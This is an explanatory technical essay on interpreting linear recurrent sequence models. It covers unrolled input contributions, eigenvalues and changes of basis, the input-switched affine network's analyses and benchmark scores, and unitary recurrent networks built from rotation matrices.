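# Interpreting linear sequence models through the matrices they compute with

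## What a linear sequence model is, and how a matrix describes each step

A sequence model takes in items one after another, such as the characters of a text or the readings of a sensor, and predicts something from them, most often the next item. Language models, the best-known kind, split text into tokens (characters, words or pieces of words), turn each token into a list of numbers and pass those numbers through layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are set by training on large amounts of text rather than by hand, so a trained model comes with no explanation of how it produces its answers. Interpretability research tries to provide one.

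How hard that job is depends a good deal on the kind of arithmetic. Multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers) is a linear operation, so applying it to a sum gives the sum of the separate results. An analyst can therefore split the input into parts, follow each part separately and add up the results. Nonlinear functions don't allow this. For example, the function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, turns 1 into 0.76 and 2 into 0.96. If it were linear, it would turn 2 into 0.76 + 0.76, or 1.52.

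Neural networks need nonlinear functions somewhere, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single matrix can. But some sequence models use no nonlinear function in the step that updates their memory from one moment to the next. In those models, a whole text acts on the memory as a product of matrices, and linear algebra applies to that product exactly.

### Taking the nonlinear function out of the recurrence

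A recurrent neural network carries what it has read so far in a hidden state, a vector h of fixed length. At each timestep t it combines the old hidden state with the current input x_t. The basic version does this with two matrices and a nonlinear function:

h_t = tanh(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

To predict the next token, the network applies a readout, here an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a fixed vector). The readout produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by about 2.7, whatever the other logits are.

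Networks of this basic kind are hard to train on long sequences, because the training signal tends to shrink towards zero or blow up as it passes back through many timesteps. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, was a response to the shrinking. It keeps a second vector, the cell state c, and controls it with gates:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

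h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate f_t sets how much of each old cell entry is kept, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate g_t is added, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell is passed to the hidden state. Every gate entry lies between 0 and 1. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014, is similar but has only two gates and a single state.

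The first line of the LSTM is not a linear recurrence, because the network computes f_t, i_t and g_t from the previous hidden state as well as from the input, so changing the old state also changes the multipliers. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung et al., 2024) removed this dependence by computing the gates from x_t alone. It also dropped the tanh functions and the output gate, leaving a "minimal" LSTM whose update is h_t = f_t ⊙ h_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t. This recurrence is linear because the multiplier does not depend on the state, although the gates still vary from token to token.

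The operation is cruder for the basic network, since it just deletes the tanh. Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) did this in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and tested the result on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with long inputs. Accuracy rose on the four tasks where these basic networks beat guessing, for example from 43.9% to 50.4% on nested list operations and from 69.9% to 72.2% on images that the network reads pixel by pixel. The network still had nonlinear blocks between its six layers, so deleting the tanh did not make the whole network linear.

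### One contribution per input

Every linear recurrence has the form

h_t = W_t h_(t−1) + b_t

where W_t is the transition matrix at timestep t and b_t is the term that the current input adds. Substituting the formula for h_(t−1) into the formula for h_t, and so on back to the start, unrolls it into a sum:

h_t = b_t + W_t b_(t−1) + W_t W_(t−1) b_(t−2) + … + (W_t … W_1) h_0

Each earlier input appears in one term, multiplied by all the transition matrices that came after it. That term is the input's contribution.

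For example, a model might have two tokens, a and b, and a state of two numbers. Token a swaps the two numbers and then adds b_a = (1, 0). Token b halves the first number, leaves the second unchanged and then adds b_b = (0, 1). Its matrix W_b has 0.5 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the state starts at (0, 0) and the model reads "a b a", the state is (1, 0) after the first a and (0.5, 1) after b. The last a swaps this to (1, 0.5) and adds (1, 0), which gives (2, 0.5).

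The sum gives the same result. The first a contributes (1, 0), which b halves to (0.5, 0) and the last a swaps to (0, 0.5). The b contributes (0, 1), which the last a swaps to (1, 0). The last a contributes (1, 0), which no later step changes. These three contributions add up to (2, 0.5).

A token's contribution depends on the tokens after it, but not on those before it. If the first letter is replaced so that the model reads "b b a", the second and third letters still contribute (1, 0) each. In *Input Switched Affine Networks*, Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) identify this as the main difference from an ordinary recurrent network, where a string's effect depends on the network's state before reading it. They built a character-level language model with this property. Its readout is also affine, so each earlier character adds a definite amount to the logit of each possible next character.

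A whole string can also be collapsed into a single step. Reading "a b a" from any starting state halves the second number and then adds (2, 0.5), and a model could store that one affine map and apply it whenever the string occurs. (Appending a constant 1 to the state and putting b in an extra column of the matrix turns each step into a pure matrix multiplication, with no separate addition.) Because the grouping of the steps doesn't matter, one processor can combine the first thousand tokens into a single map while another combines the next thousand. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives such parallel processing of long sequences as the reason recent designs prefer linear updates, a choice that had little to do with transparency.

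### Where the transition matrix comes from

The word "linear" covers three kinds of model, and the differences between them matter a lot for interpretation. The matrix can stay the same at every step, the token can select it from a list, or a layer can compute it afresh at each step. The literature doesn't always separate these kinds. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, divides linear memories into time-invariant and time-varying ones, which puts the last two kinds in the same group. Merrill and colleagues use a single definition for all three.

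| Transition matrix | Example | What stays nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Linear Recurrent Unit | Softmax; the layers between recurrences |
| Chosen by the token | Input-switched affine network | Softmax; the choice itself is a table lookup |
| Computed from the layer's input | Mamba, delta-rule layers | Softmax; the computation of gates and matrices; the layers between recurrences |

If W_t is the same matrix W at every step, an input from k steps ago is multiplied by W^k in the current state. The state is then linear in the inputs as well as in the previous state. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026) shows that stacking such layers without nonlinearities between them lengthens the memory, but the stack can still compute only linear functions of the input.

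This limit is severe for text. Foerster and colleagues trained a network with one fixed matrix and an affine readout on Wikipedia text, and its loss was stuck at 3.1 bits per character at every size they tried. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the true next character, and guessing evenly among the 27 symbols gives a loss of 4.75. A naive Bayes model, which treats every earlier character as separate evidence, got 3.3. The two losses are close because the fixed-matrix network also treats each earlier character separately, so a "q" five characters back changes the logits the same way no matter which characters stand between. When the current character determined the matrix, the loss fell to 1.58. Orvieto and colleagues also used a fixed matrix, so their good results depend on the nonlinear blocks between layers.

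When the matrix depends on the input, the state is still linear in the previous state but no longer linear in the inputs. In the term W_3 W_2 b_1, all three factors depend on tokens, so the tokens' effects multiply. Lizaire and colleagues prove that networks with this kind of multiplication compute polynomials of their inputs, even without nonlinear activations. Order and context can matter, as in "a b a", where the later letters determine which coordinate the first one ends up in.

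The third kind, where the layer computes its matrix, is the one used in current language models. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write such a layer as H_t = A(x_t) H_(t−1) + B(x_t), followed by a decoder that produces the layer's output, where A, B and the decoder are in general nonlinear functions of x_t. Their state H is a matrix, which is equivalent to several state vectors side by side. The input x_t is the layer's input, not the token. The two are nearly the same in the lowest layer, but higher up, x_t is the output of the layers below and already mixes in earlier tokens. The transition matrix at a given word therefore depends on the text before it. The rule from the toy example, that changing an earlier token leaves later contributions unchanged, still holds for the layer's inputs but fails for the words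 of the text. In a model with dozens of such layers, each layer updates its state linearly given its matrices, but those matrices depend nonlinearly on the text.

### Changing coordinates, and what eigenvalues measure

The two numbers in the toy model's state have no privileged meaning. The model could instead store half their sum and half their difference, so that (2, 0.5) becomes (1.25, 0.75), and make the same predictions once the matrices, the added vectors and the readout are adjusted to match. More generally, a change of basis uses any invertible matrix P to replace h by P⁻¹h, each W by P⁻¹WP, each b by P⁻¹b and the readout matrix R by RP. The predictions stay the same because the P's cancel. An ordinary recurrent network doesn't permit this, because tanh acts on each coordinate separately and gives different results in different coordinates.

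An analyst can use this freedom to choose coordinates in which the matrices are simple. In the sum-and-difference basis, the swap W_a is diagonal. It multiplies the sum by 1 and the difference by −1. These factors are its eigenvalues, and the directions they scale are its eigenvectors. Orvieto and colleagues rely on the fact that almost every square matrix is diagonal in some basis if complex numbers are allowed. When the transition matrix is fixed, an analyst can answer most questions about memory from its eigenvalues, because after k steps the state's component along each eigenvector has been multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue k times.

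The size of an eigenvalue sets the rate of forgetting. After a hundred steps, about 0.003% of an input remains if the eigenvalue is 0.9, and 37% if it is 0.99. Above 1, the state grows without bound. *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings* (Ng and Kutz, 2026) gives the matching condition for stability: without further input, the state settles down if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. A negative eigenvalue flips a direction at each step. Grazzi and colleagues use this to track whether the number of ones in a string is odd. Their state is a single number, updated by h → 1 − h whenever a 1 comes in, so over a run of ones it goes 1, 0, 1, 0. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and rotate the state in a plane. For example, a quarter turn has eigenvalues i and −i, and four quarter turns return the state to where it began.

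This analysis is safe when the same matrix is applied at every step, but it can be badly misleading when the matrix changes between steps. In the toy model, the basis that makes W_a diagonal gives W_b off-diagonal entries of −0.25, and no basis makes both diagonal. For a worse case, suppose one matrix moves the second coordinate into the first and doubles it, while another moves the first into the second and doubles it, and each discards everything else. All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, so by the rule above the model should quickly forget everything. But when the two matrices are applied in turn, one coordinate grows fourfold every two steps.

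In *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models*, Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues (2025) claim a link between eigenvalues and memory only where the matrix is fixed or where every matrix is diagonal in the same basis. In those cases, the influence of input j on output t scales with the product of the eigenvalues at the steps between them. Mamba, a widely used language-model layer, falls under the diagonal case. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, so along each coordinate an old input's influence can fade but never regain strength.

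### The same sum as a table, and attention

The table below shows what each source contributes to the toy model's output when the readout returns only the first number of the state. Each row gives the output after one more token.

| After reading | From the first a | From b | From the last a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | | | 1 |
| a b | 0.5 | 0 | | 0.5 |
| a b a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The middle columns form a token-to-token matrix, in which entry (i, j) is the strength with which the input at position j enters the output at position i. The upper right is empty because later tokens can't affect earlier outputs. The survey *Visual Mamba* (2024) writes each entry as a product of the vector that writes the input into the state, the transition matrices in between and the readout, applied in that order. The table adds no information to the unrolled sum, and it doesn't show everything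 the state holds. The bottom row has a 0 for the first a, although the state still holds 0.5 of it in the second coordinate, which the readout doesn't use. One more a would swap it back into the coordinate that the readout uses.

Only some tables can arise this way, because the whole past has to pass through the state. If the state has N numbers, any block of the table taken from on or below the diagonal has at most N independent rows. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), Dao and Gu also proved the converse, that every table with this property corresponds to some linear recurrence. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), their paper, uses this correspondence to apply ideas from transformers to recurrent layers.

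Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models since 2017, produce such a table directly. Each attention layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To form the output at position i, the layer takes the inner product of query i with the key of every position up to i, divides by a constant, and passes the resulting scores through a softmax to get positive weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the values. The layer has no fixed-size state and uses every earlier key and value each time, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the length of the text. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one replaces the exponential in the softmax with a plain inner product of transformed queries and keys and leaves out the normalisation, the sum over earlier tokens can be kept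 as a running total, a memory matrix to which each token adds one term. This is a linear recurrence whose transition matrix is the identity, so earlier terms stay in the memory unchanged. Ordinary attention is also linear in a restricted sense, because its output is a weighted sum of the values, but the weights depend on the whole text so far through an exponential.

### Three positions

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these facts. Foerster and colleagues made interpretability a design constraint. They accepted that such models usually perform somewhat worse, and argued that in areas such as medicine or sentencing people won't, or shouldn't, use a system whose decisions they can't trace. On this view, designers should build in linearity and keep nonlinear functions out of the path they want to interpret.

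A second approach starts from models that people already use. Linear recurrences came back into use because they are fast, and models built on them already contain matrices that can be studied. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024), for example, computes token-to-token matrices for Mamba and finds that they look much like a transformer's attention. This approach doesn't require giving up performance, but the matrices don't show the nonlinear computations that produce them.

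Others prefer to interpret LSTMs and transformers without changing their architecture. They probe the hidden state, look for recurring patterns in the gates, or freeze a transformer's attention weights at the values they took on one input, which makes the rest of the computation linear for that input only. Their reasons are mostly practical. The systems that most need explaining were not designed to be explained, and a method that works only on specially built networks can't be applied to them.

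Much of the disagreement is about what a model loses by being linear. If a linear state can't do something that language or reasoning requires, then the transparent model solves an easier problem, and the models in use will keep their nonlinear parts. But the positions also differ over how much linearity helps us understand a model. Any change of basis yields another set of matrices with identical behaviour, so the individual numbers in W_a can't be the algorithm, and someone has to find the coordinates in which an algorithm becomes visible, if there are any. People also disagree about what the contributions of individual inputs explain. The first a in "a b a" supplied exactly (0, 0.5) of the final state, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether this explains the state or only lists its parts.

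## A network built to be read: one matrix per character

Foerster and colleagues made the fullest case for building linearity into a network, using a character-level model called the input-switched affine network (ISAN). In an ISAN, each character has its own transition matrix and its own added vector, and there is no nonlinearity before the final softmax. They acknowledged that networks explained only after training often perform extremely well, but thought them hard to interpret.

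### Earlier models with one matrix per symbol

The idea that a symbol can act as a matrix is older than the ISAN. Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, used it to describe random sequences. His models have a state vector whose entries add up to 1, and one matrix for each symbol. To find the probability of a string, one multiplies the starting state by the matrices of its symbols in order and adds up the entries of the result. (Automata theorists study much the same product under the name "weighted automaton".)

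His example has two symbols and the starting state (2/3, 1/3). The matrix for a has rows (1/8, 1/5) and (3/8, 0), and the matrix for b has rows (1/8, 4/5) and (3/8, 0). Applying b's matrix to the starting state gives (0.35, 0.25). The entries add up to 0.6, the probability that the sequence starts with b. Applying a's matrix to (0.35, 0.25) gives about (0.094, 0.131), so the probability of "ba" is 0.225. Each symbol's matrix therefore gives the symbol's probability and updates the state after it.

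Hidden Markov models, which were popular in speech processing at the time, are a special case. In these models a system moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol from each, so the matrices never contain negative numbers. Jaeger allowed negative entries and showed what they add with a model he called a "probability clock", whose state has three numbers. Reading an a rotates the state by one radian and halves it, while reading a b resets it. During a run of a's, the probability of another a rises and falls about once every six symbols. No hidden Markov model reproduces this exactly, and even a reasonable approximation needs at least six hidden states.

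Jaeger also proved that two of his models that are no larger than necessary describe the same random process if and only if a change of basis that preserves the sum of the state's entries turns one into the other. He then used such a change of basis to make a model easier to read without changing its behaviour. In what he called an interpretable model, each entry of the state is the probability of a particular future event. For the clock, the entries can be the probabilities that the next two symbols are "aa", that they are "ab", and that the next symbol is "b".

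The matrices in these models must never give any string a negative probability, however long the string is, though Jaeger had no general way to check this for a given set of matrices. That makes it difficult to train the models by adjusting the entries a little at a time, as one trains a neural network.

Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a matrix per character for a different reason. If the hidden state records that the text so far could be a verb stem, such as "fix" or "break", and the next character is "i", then "n" is a good guess for the one after, because the ending "ing" is likely. Either fact alone gives less than half as much evidence. An ordinary recurrent network adds a term for the character to a term for the state, which is a poor way to represent such a conjunction. So they made the matrix that multiplies the state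 depend on the character. On a corpus of machine-learning papers, their network reached a loss of 1.56 bits per character, against 1.65 for an ordinary recurrent network with slightly more parameters (the numbers that training sets).

Their network still applied a tanh after each multiplication. They described the version with a full matrix for every character as the nonlinear counterpart of Jaeger's model. Both networks in their comparison had the tanh, so the comparison is evidence about the effect of switching matrices, but not about whether a network that switches them still needs the tanh.

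### Dividing a prediction among the characters

The ISAN keeps the switching and drops the tanh. Writing W[x] and b[x] for the matrix and vector that belong to character x, its equations are:

h_t = W[x_t] h_(t−1) + b[x_t]

l_t = R h_t + r

Here l_t is the vector of logits, R is the readout matrix and r is a fixed vector. The softmax accepts any logits, so the matrices can have any entries and ordinary training works. This removes Jaeger's constraint, but the state is then linearly related to the logits rather than to the probabilities.

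Foerster and colleagues analysed a model that read Text8, a file of Wikipedia text reduced to the 26 letters and the space. Its hidden state had 216 numbers, and all but about 6,000 of its 1,271,619 parameters were in the 27 matrices and their added vectors.

The contribution of the character at position s to the logits at position t is

κ(s, t) = R W[x_t] … W[x_(s+1)] b[x_s]

and the logits are exactly r plus the sum of all the contributions, including one from the learned starting state. A change of basis leaves these contributions as they are, which makes them safer objects to study than the entries of the matrices. (Whether they are the only exact way of dividing up the logits is another matter.)

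Slightly larger matrices can absorb the added vectors b[x], so models with and without the vectors can express the same functions. But training found a good solution only when the vectors were included. When the group trained models without them, the loss got stuck at 4.1 bits per character, about what a model gets from letter frequencies alone.

In the best-known example, the input is "annual reve", and the next letter could be "n", as in "revenue", or "r", as in "reverse". The contributions of the space and the letters "reve" alone add up to a higher logit for "r". The contributions of "annual" and the space before it raise the logit of "n" relative to that of "r" by enough that the network predicts "n". This effect can be calculated exactly because the network computes its logits by adding these contributions.

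Removing the contributions of "annual" gives exactly the logits that the network would produce if it started from a state of zeros and read only "reve" with its space. This holds only when the removed word comes at the beginning of the text. If an analyst removes the contributions of a word in the middle, the matrices of its letters still act on everything that came earlier, so the result differs from what the network would compute if the word were missing.

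The same reasoning makes it easy to measure how much context the network uses. Keeping only the contributions of the last n characters is equivalent to starting the network with a hidden state of zeros n characters back. Foerster's group found that predictions improve rapidly as n goes from 0 to 10 and hardly at all after that. Similarly, the average length of a contribution vector decays exponentially with distance, at one rate over the first ten or so characters and at a slower rate after that. They suggest that the fast decay reflects information that matters within a word, and the slow decay information carried across words and sentences. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the usual length of English words. Vector length is a rough measure of influence, because a contribution that added 5 to every logit would be long but wouldn't change any probability.

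Spaces mattered far more than other characters. With every contribution except those of the spaces set to zero, the median loss still fell below 1 bit per character once the network was more than three letters into a word. The formula for κ shows why. After "reve", the contribution of the preceding space is R W[e] W[v] W[e] W[r] b[_], where b[_] is the space's vector, so it depends on every letter since the space. Most of the information comes from those letters, even though the contribution is assigned to the space. In a chart of contributions, a tall bar over a character may therefore be due to the characters after it.

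Because contributions are additive, Foerster and colleagues could also calculate a word's contribution by summing those of its letters and the space before it. When the network was predicting the letters of "than", the words "was" and "higher" made large contributions, as one would expect if the model had learned the pattern of English comparisons.

### Agreement with letter statistics

Before neural networks, people commonly predicted text by counting how often characters and short strings occur. A unigram model uses only the frequency of each character, and a bigram model uses how often one character follows another. Longer n-gram models use the previous few characters, and mix in the counts for shorter strings when the longer ones are too rare for their counts to be reliable.

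The trained ISAN contains recognisable versions of the two simplest n-gram models, the unigram and the bigram. Applying the softmax to r alone gives probabilities close to the unigram frequencies. Adding the immediate contribution of one character, R b[x], gives probabilities close to the bigram frequencies for that character. The group showed this in detail for the letter "c" and in summary for all 27 symbols, where the readout of b[x] predicted the next character better than the overall letter frequencies did. That comparison is a weak test, but the agreement is not trivial, because training optimises the predictions from the full sum and doesn't require the first two terms to make sensible predictions by themselves.

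The resemblance weakens in how the models combine their estimates. N-gram models of this type add weighted probabilities, while an ISAN adds contributions to the logits, so each contribution multiplies the odds. A distant character whose contribution is near zero multiplies the odds by about 1 and barely changes the prediction. The network can therefore start from letter frequencies and correct them character by character, whereas an n-gram model weights the estimate from each length of context.

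### Directions that the readout ignores

The readout matrix R maps the 216-dimensional state to 27 logits. The logits can depend on at most 27 independent directions in the state, so at least 189 independent directions have no effect on the current prediction. Foerster and colleagues changed basis to separate the two sets, which they called the readout subspace and the computational subspace.

A later transition matrix can move anything from the 189 dimensions into the 27, as the swap did in the two-number model.

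After making this split, they looked again at the 27 vectors b[x]. In the original coordinates, the length of b[x] correlated closely with how common the character x is. Almost all of this correlation came from the computational subspace. In the readout subspace, the vectors for vowels resembled one another, and so did the vectors for consonants. The computational parts of the vectors did not separate vowels from consonants. The group concluded that the part of the state that does not directly affect the readout encodes how surprising a letter is.

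A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. For every character except the space, the matrix had one singular value far larger than the rest. The direction it stretched most was closely related to the readout's direction for predicting a space. So how strongly a letter's matrix acts on the state depends a good deal on whether the network was predicting that the word would end there. This makes sense because a letter in place of a predicted space changes which words are still possible, but the correlation alone doesn't show that the network uses the direction to account for that change.

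These findings are less secure than the ones about contributions. The 189 directions that R maps to zero are well defined in any coordinates, but lengths, right angles and singular values all change if one rewrites the state with a P that stretches some axes, even though the predictions stay the same. The link between length and letter frequency therefore depends on the coordinates that training happened to arrive at. It may reflect how the network learns, but it can't be part of what the network computes.

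A related property holds in any basis. For a fixed continuation such as "nue", the logits after reading it are an affine function of the state before it. A table with a row for every possible history and columns for the logits after every possible continuation would therefore have at most 217 linearly independent rows, one for each number in the state and one for the constant terms. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) uses a version of the ISAN without added vectors as a formal model for studying this kind of structure in language models generally. It also proves that, on texts of T tokens, an ordinary ISAN with a state about T times as large can imitate a variant whose matrices may differ from one position to the next. The proof gives each position its own block of the state, and every transition moves the contents to the next block.

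### Counting brackets

None of these analyses gives the full algorithm the Text8 model uses to predict text. To show that a complete account is possible in principle, Foerster and colleagues trained an ISAN with 35 hidden units on a much smaller problem. The network reads a string containing two types of bracket and tracks how deeply each type is nested.

A programmer might solve this by keeping a count for each of the two bracket types, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket. An ISAN can do the same with identity matrices and added vectors of 1 and −1. But several methods give the same answers, so the trained network's outputs alone can't show which one it uses.

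After a change of basis, the matrices show a delay line, which is a row of slots in which a value moves one slot at a time. An opening bracket moves the value one way, a closing bracket moves it back, and its position gives the depth. In the coordinates that training produces, there is no reason to expect a single unit to correspond to a count.

A simplified version with four slots per bracket type, for depths 0 to 3, shows how matrices can do this. The line for round brackets starts as (1, 0, 0, 0). In the block that acts on this line, the matrix for "(" has ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 0, 0). The matrix for ")" has ones just above the diagonal instead and undoes the move. Both matrices have the identity in the block for curly brackets, so the line for curly brackets doesn't change. The table follows the two lines through a short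 string.

| After reading | Line for round brackets | Line for curly brackets | Depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 and 0 |
| ( | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 1 and 0 |
| ( { | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| ( { ( | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 2 and 1 |
| ( { | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 and 1 |

Delay lines use more of the state than plain counters do, but they suit a linear readout. If the output must have a separate signal for each depth, the readout can copy the slots directly. No affine map can produce these signals from a single number that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, because each of the map's outputs changes by the same amount every time the number increases by one.

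A plain counter could count to any depth, but a delay line runs out of slots. In the four-slot version, a fourth "(" in a row pushes the 1 off the end, leaving all zeros, and no number of closing brackets brings the 1 back. Someone who had read the matrices would know at which depth to expect this failure, while testing only on shallow strings would give no warning of it. Identifying the delay line is the paper's best result in support of transparent design, because it reveals the model's method, whereas the contributions show only amounts.

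This result is also the furthest from practical use. The researchers knew what a correct solution had to compute, which helps a great deal in finding a revealing basis, and the state had only 35 numbers. For text, nobody can write down the correct solution in advance. The Text8 model also seems to use many directions in its hidden state. When the researchers ranked the directions in which the hidden state varies, the ISAN's variance was spread more evenly over them than that of ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs. They present this as fuller use of the available space, but it also makes the model harder to analyse, because no small set of directions summarises what the state is doing.

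### Scores against LSTMs

The case for the ISAN also depends on how much predictive performance it gives up. Foerster and colleagues compared it on Text8 with networks that had the same maximum number of parameters. The scores are losses in bits per character, so lower is better.

| Network | 80,000 parameters | 320,000 | 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAN | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| LSTM | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
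| GRU | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| Basic recurrent network | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.59 |

The ISAN is clearly behind at the smallest size and level at the largest. Dividing the parameters among 27 matrices explains the gap at the smallest size fairly well, because 80,000 parameters then allow a state of only about 53 numbers, and the readout uses 27 dimensions of that state.

Adding a nonlinear readout to the fixed-matrix network lowered its loss from 3.1 to 2.15 bits, again regardless of size. This closes much of the gap to the network with one matrix per character, but that network still does better by more than half a bit.

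The rival scores came from *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016), which tuned each architecture with hundreds to thousands of training runs. The ISAN went through the same tuning system. The study's main finding was that all the common recurrent architectures, if trained carefully enough, can store about 5 bits of information about a task per parameter, and that this capacity limits performance on tasks such as language modelling. If so, different networks with the same 1.28 million parameters would perform similarly whether or not their recurrence was linear, which makes the tie on Text8 less impressive. The tie shows that linearity did no harm at this size, but it doesn't show what happens when parameters are plentiful.

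On the Billion Word Benchmark, a much larger collection of text, the best LSTM of Foerster and colleagues reached 1.1 bits per character with 44 million parameters. An ISAN with 512 hidden units and 18 million parameters reached 1.4, and enlarging it to 768 units and 41 million parameters improved this only to 1.36. Over a hundred characters, the remaining difference of 0.26 bits per character means that the LSTM assigns the true text a probability about 67 million times higher than the larger ISAN does. The experiments took too long for automatic tuning, so the group set the training options by hand. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap for the ISAN, but it would have been very unlikely to close it.

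All these scores are dated. The competing models were recurrent networks from 2016, before transformers took over language modelling, and samples from the Text8 model are coherent for only a few words at a time. One begins "annual revenue seven five three million one nine nine eight the rest of". The comparison with the LSTM still matters because it shows how much performance was given up for transparency when both designs were serious candidates.

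### Too many tokens, too many matrices

An ISAN has one matrix per character, so each step takes little computation because it uses only the current character's parameters. With K possible inputs, a step takes about 1/K as much arithmetic as in an ordinary recurrent network with the same total number of parameters. But that total also grows with K, which becomes a problem when there are many possible inputs.

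The group saw this when they treated pairs of characters as single tokens, which gives 27 × 27, or 729, possible inputs. With 1.3 million parameters, the LSTM reached 3.4 bits per pair and the ISAN 3.55. They attributed the gap to the ISAN's matrices, each of which now had to be 27 times smaller. Shrinking the matrices that much reduces the state from 216 numbers to about 41. The ISAN also becomes harder to interpret, because a readout that produces 729 logits can respond to all 41 dimensions, leaving no computational subspace. The group expected the ISAN to catch up at very large sizes, where adding parameters stops helping any architecture.

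Current language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. With 50,000 tokens and a state of 1,000 numbers, the transition matrices of a single ISAN layer would need 50 billion parameters. Most of these matrices would also train slowly, because the matrix for a rare word gets a training signal only when that word occurs, and nothing the network learns about the matrix for "cat" carries over to the one for "dog".

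Sutskever and colleagues had already met the storage problem with 86 characters. Their answer was to build each character's matrix from shared parts:

W[x] = A D[x] B

The matrices A and B are the same for all characters, and D[x] is a diagonal matrix whose entries depend on the character. With 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 diagonal entries, this takes about 2.1 million parameters instead of 86 million. The characters' matrices can no longer be arbitrary, because each is a weighted sum of the same 1,000 rank-one matrices, but what the network learns about A and B from one character now helps with the others.

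Foerster and colleagues proposed a factorisation of this kind for continuous inputs, which have no finite list of matrices. They also suggested choosing each matrix by a pair or triple of characters, which would keep the number of matrices between that of a character model and that of a word model. For very large vocabularies, they said only that the design might need some additional logic. Their result with character pairs suggests that using pairs or triples would need a much larger budget to compete. The factorisation looks more promising, and it would leave the analysis intact, because as long as the input alone determines D[x], the update is still a matrix times the old state plus a vector, and every contribution still has an exact value.

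Recent work has returned to affine maps chosen by the token, partly for speed. *Yggdrasil* (2026) uses them in a recurrent model designed to run fast on ordinary processors. It also proves that a layer of these maps alone can't track some tasks if the maps never lengthen a vector and the layer can reach only finitely many states. This holds whatever maps the layer learns and however it computes its output from the state and the current token.

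## Words as rotation matrices: the unitary recurrent network

*A Neural Model for Compositional Word Embeddings and Sentence Processing* (Bernardy and Lappin, 2022) uses only matrices that preserve lengths and angles, whereas the ISAN can learn any matrices. The network updates its state only by multiplying it by one such matrix per word. Bernardy and Lappin call it a unitary recurrent network (URN), though "orthogonal" is the stricter term because its matrices have real entries.

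Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio proposed unitary networks in 2016 to keep the training signal stable over long sequences. Their version still had a nonlinear function between timesteps, which Bernardy and Lappin removed to make the network more transparent. In an LSTM, a word's vector passes through several matrices and nonlinear functions before it affects the state, so an analyst can't tell from the vector alone what the word will do. In a URN, the word's matrix completely determines its effect on the state, and an analyst can study that matrix without running the network on any text.

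The URN is strictly compositional, meaning that the matrix of a phrase is the product of its words' matrices. The matrix for "the keys" is Q[keys] Q[the] in every sentence. This follows from the rules of matrix multiplication, so it needs no experiment. The idea predates the URN. *Modeling Compositionality with Multiplicative Recurrent Neural Networks* (2014) describes "matrix-space models" that combine words in this way, and the ISAN can do the same with its affine maps. The URN adds the restriction to orthogonal matrices, which makes further kinds of analysis possible.

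### From an embedding to a rotation

Training changes a network's numbers a little at a time, and a small change to an orthogonal matrix usually leaves it no longer orthogonal. The URN therefore stores each word as a list of numbers (its embedding) and computes the matrix from the list. The numbers fill the upper triangle of a matrix S. The lower triangle holds the same numbers with opposite signs, and the diagonal is zero. For three numbers a, b and c, the rows of S are (0, a, b), (−a, 0, c) and (−b, −c, 0). Mathematicians call such a matrix skew-symmetric. The word's matrix is its exponential:

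Q = exp(S) = I + S + S²/2 + S³/6 + …

Transposing S, which means exchanging its rows and columns, flips the sign of every entry. The transpose of exp(S) is therefore exp(−S), which is also the inverse of exp(S). A matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal by definition, so Q stays orthogonal however training changes the numbers in S.

When the state has two numbers, the embedding is a single number θ. The rows of S are (0, θ) and (−θ, 0), and S² is −θ² times the identity. The even powers in the series add up to cos θ and the odd powers to sin θ, so the rows of Q are (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). This matrix rotates every vector by the angle θ. A word with an angle of 60 degrees moves the state (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.87), and a following word with an angle of 30 degrees moves it to (0, −1).

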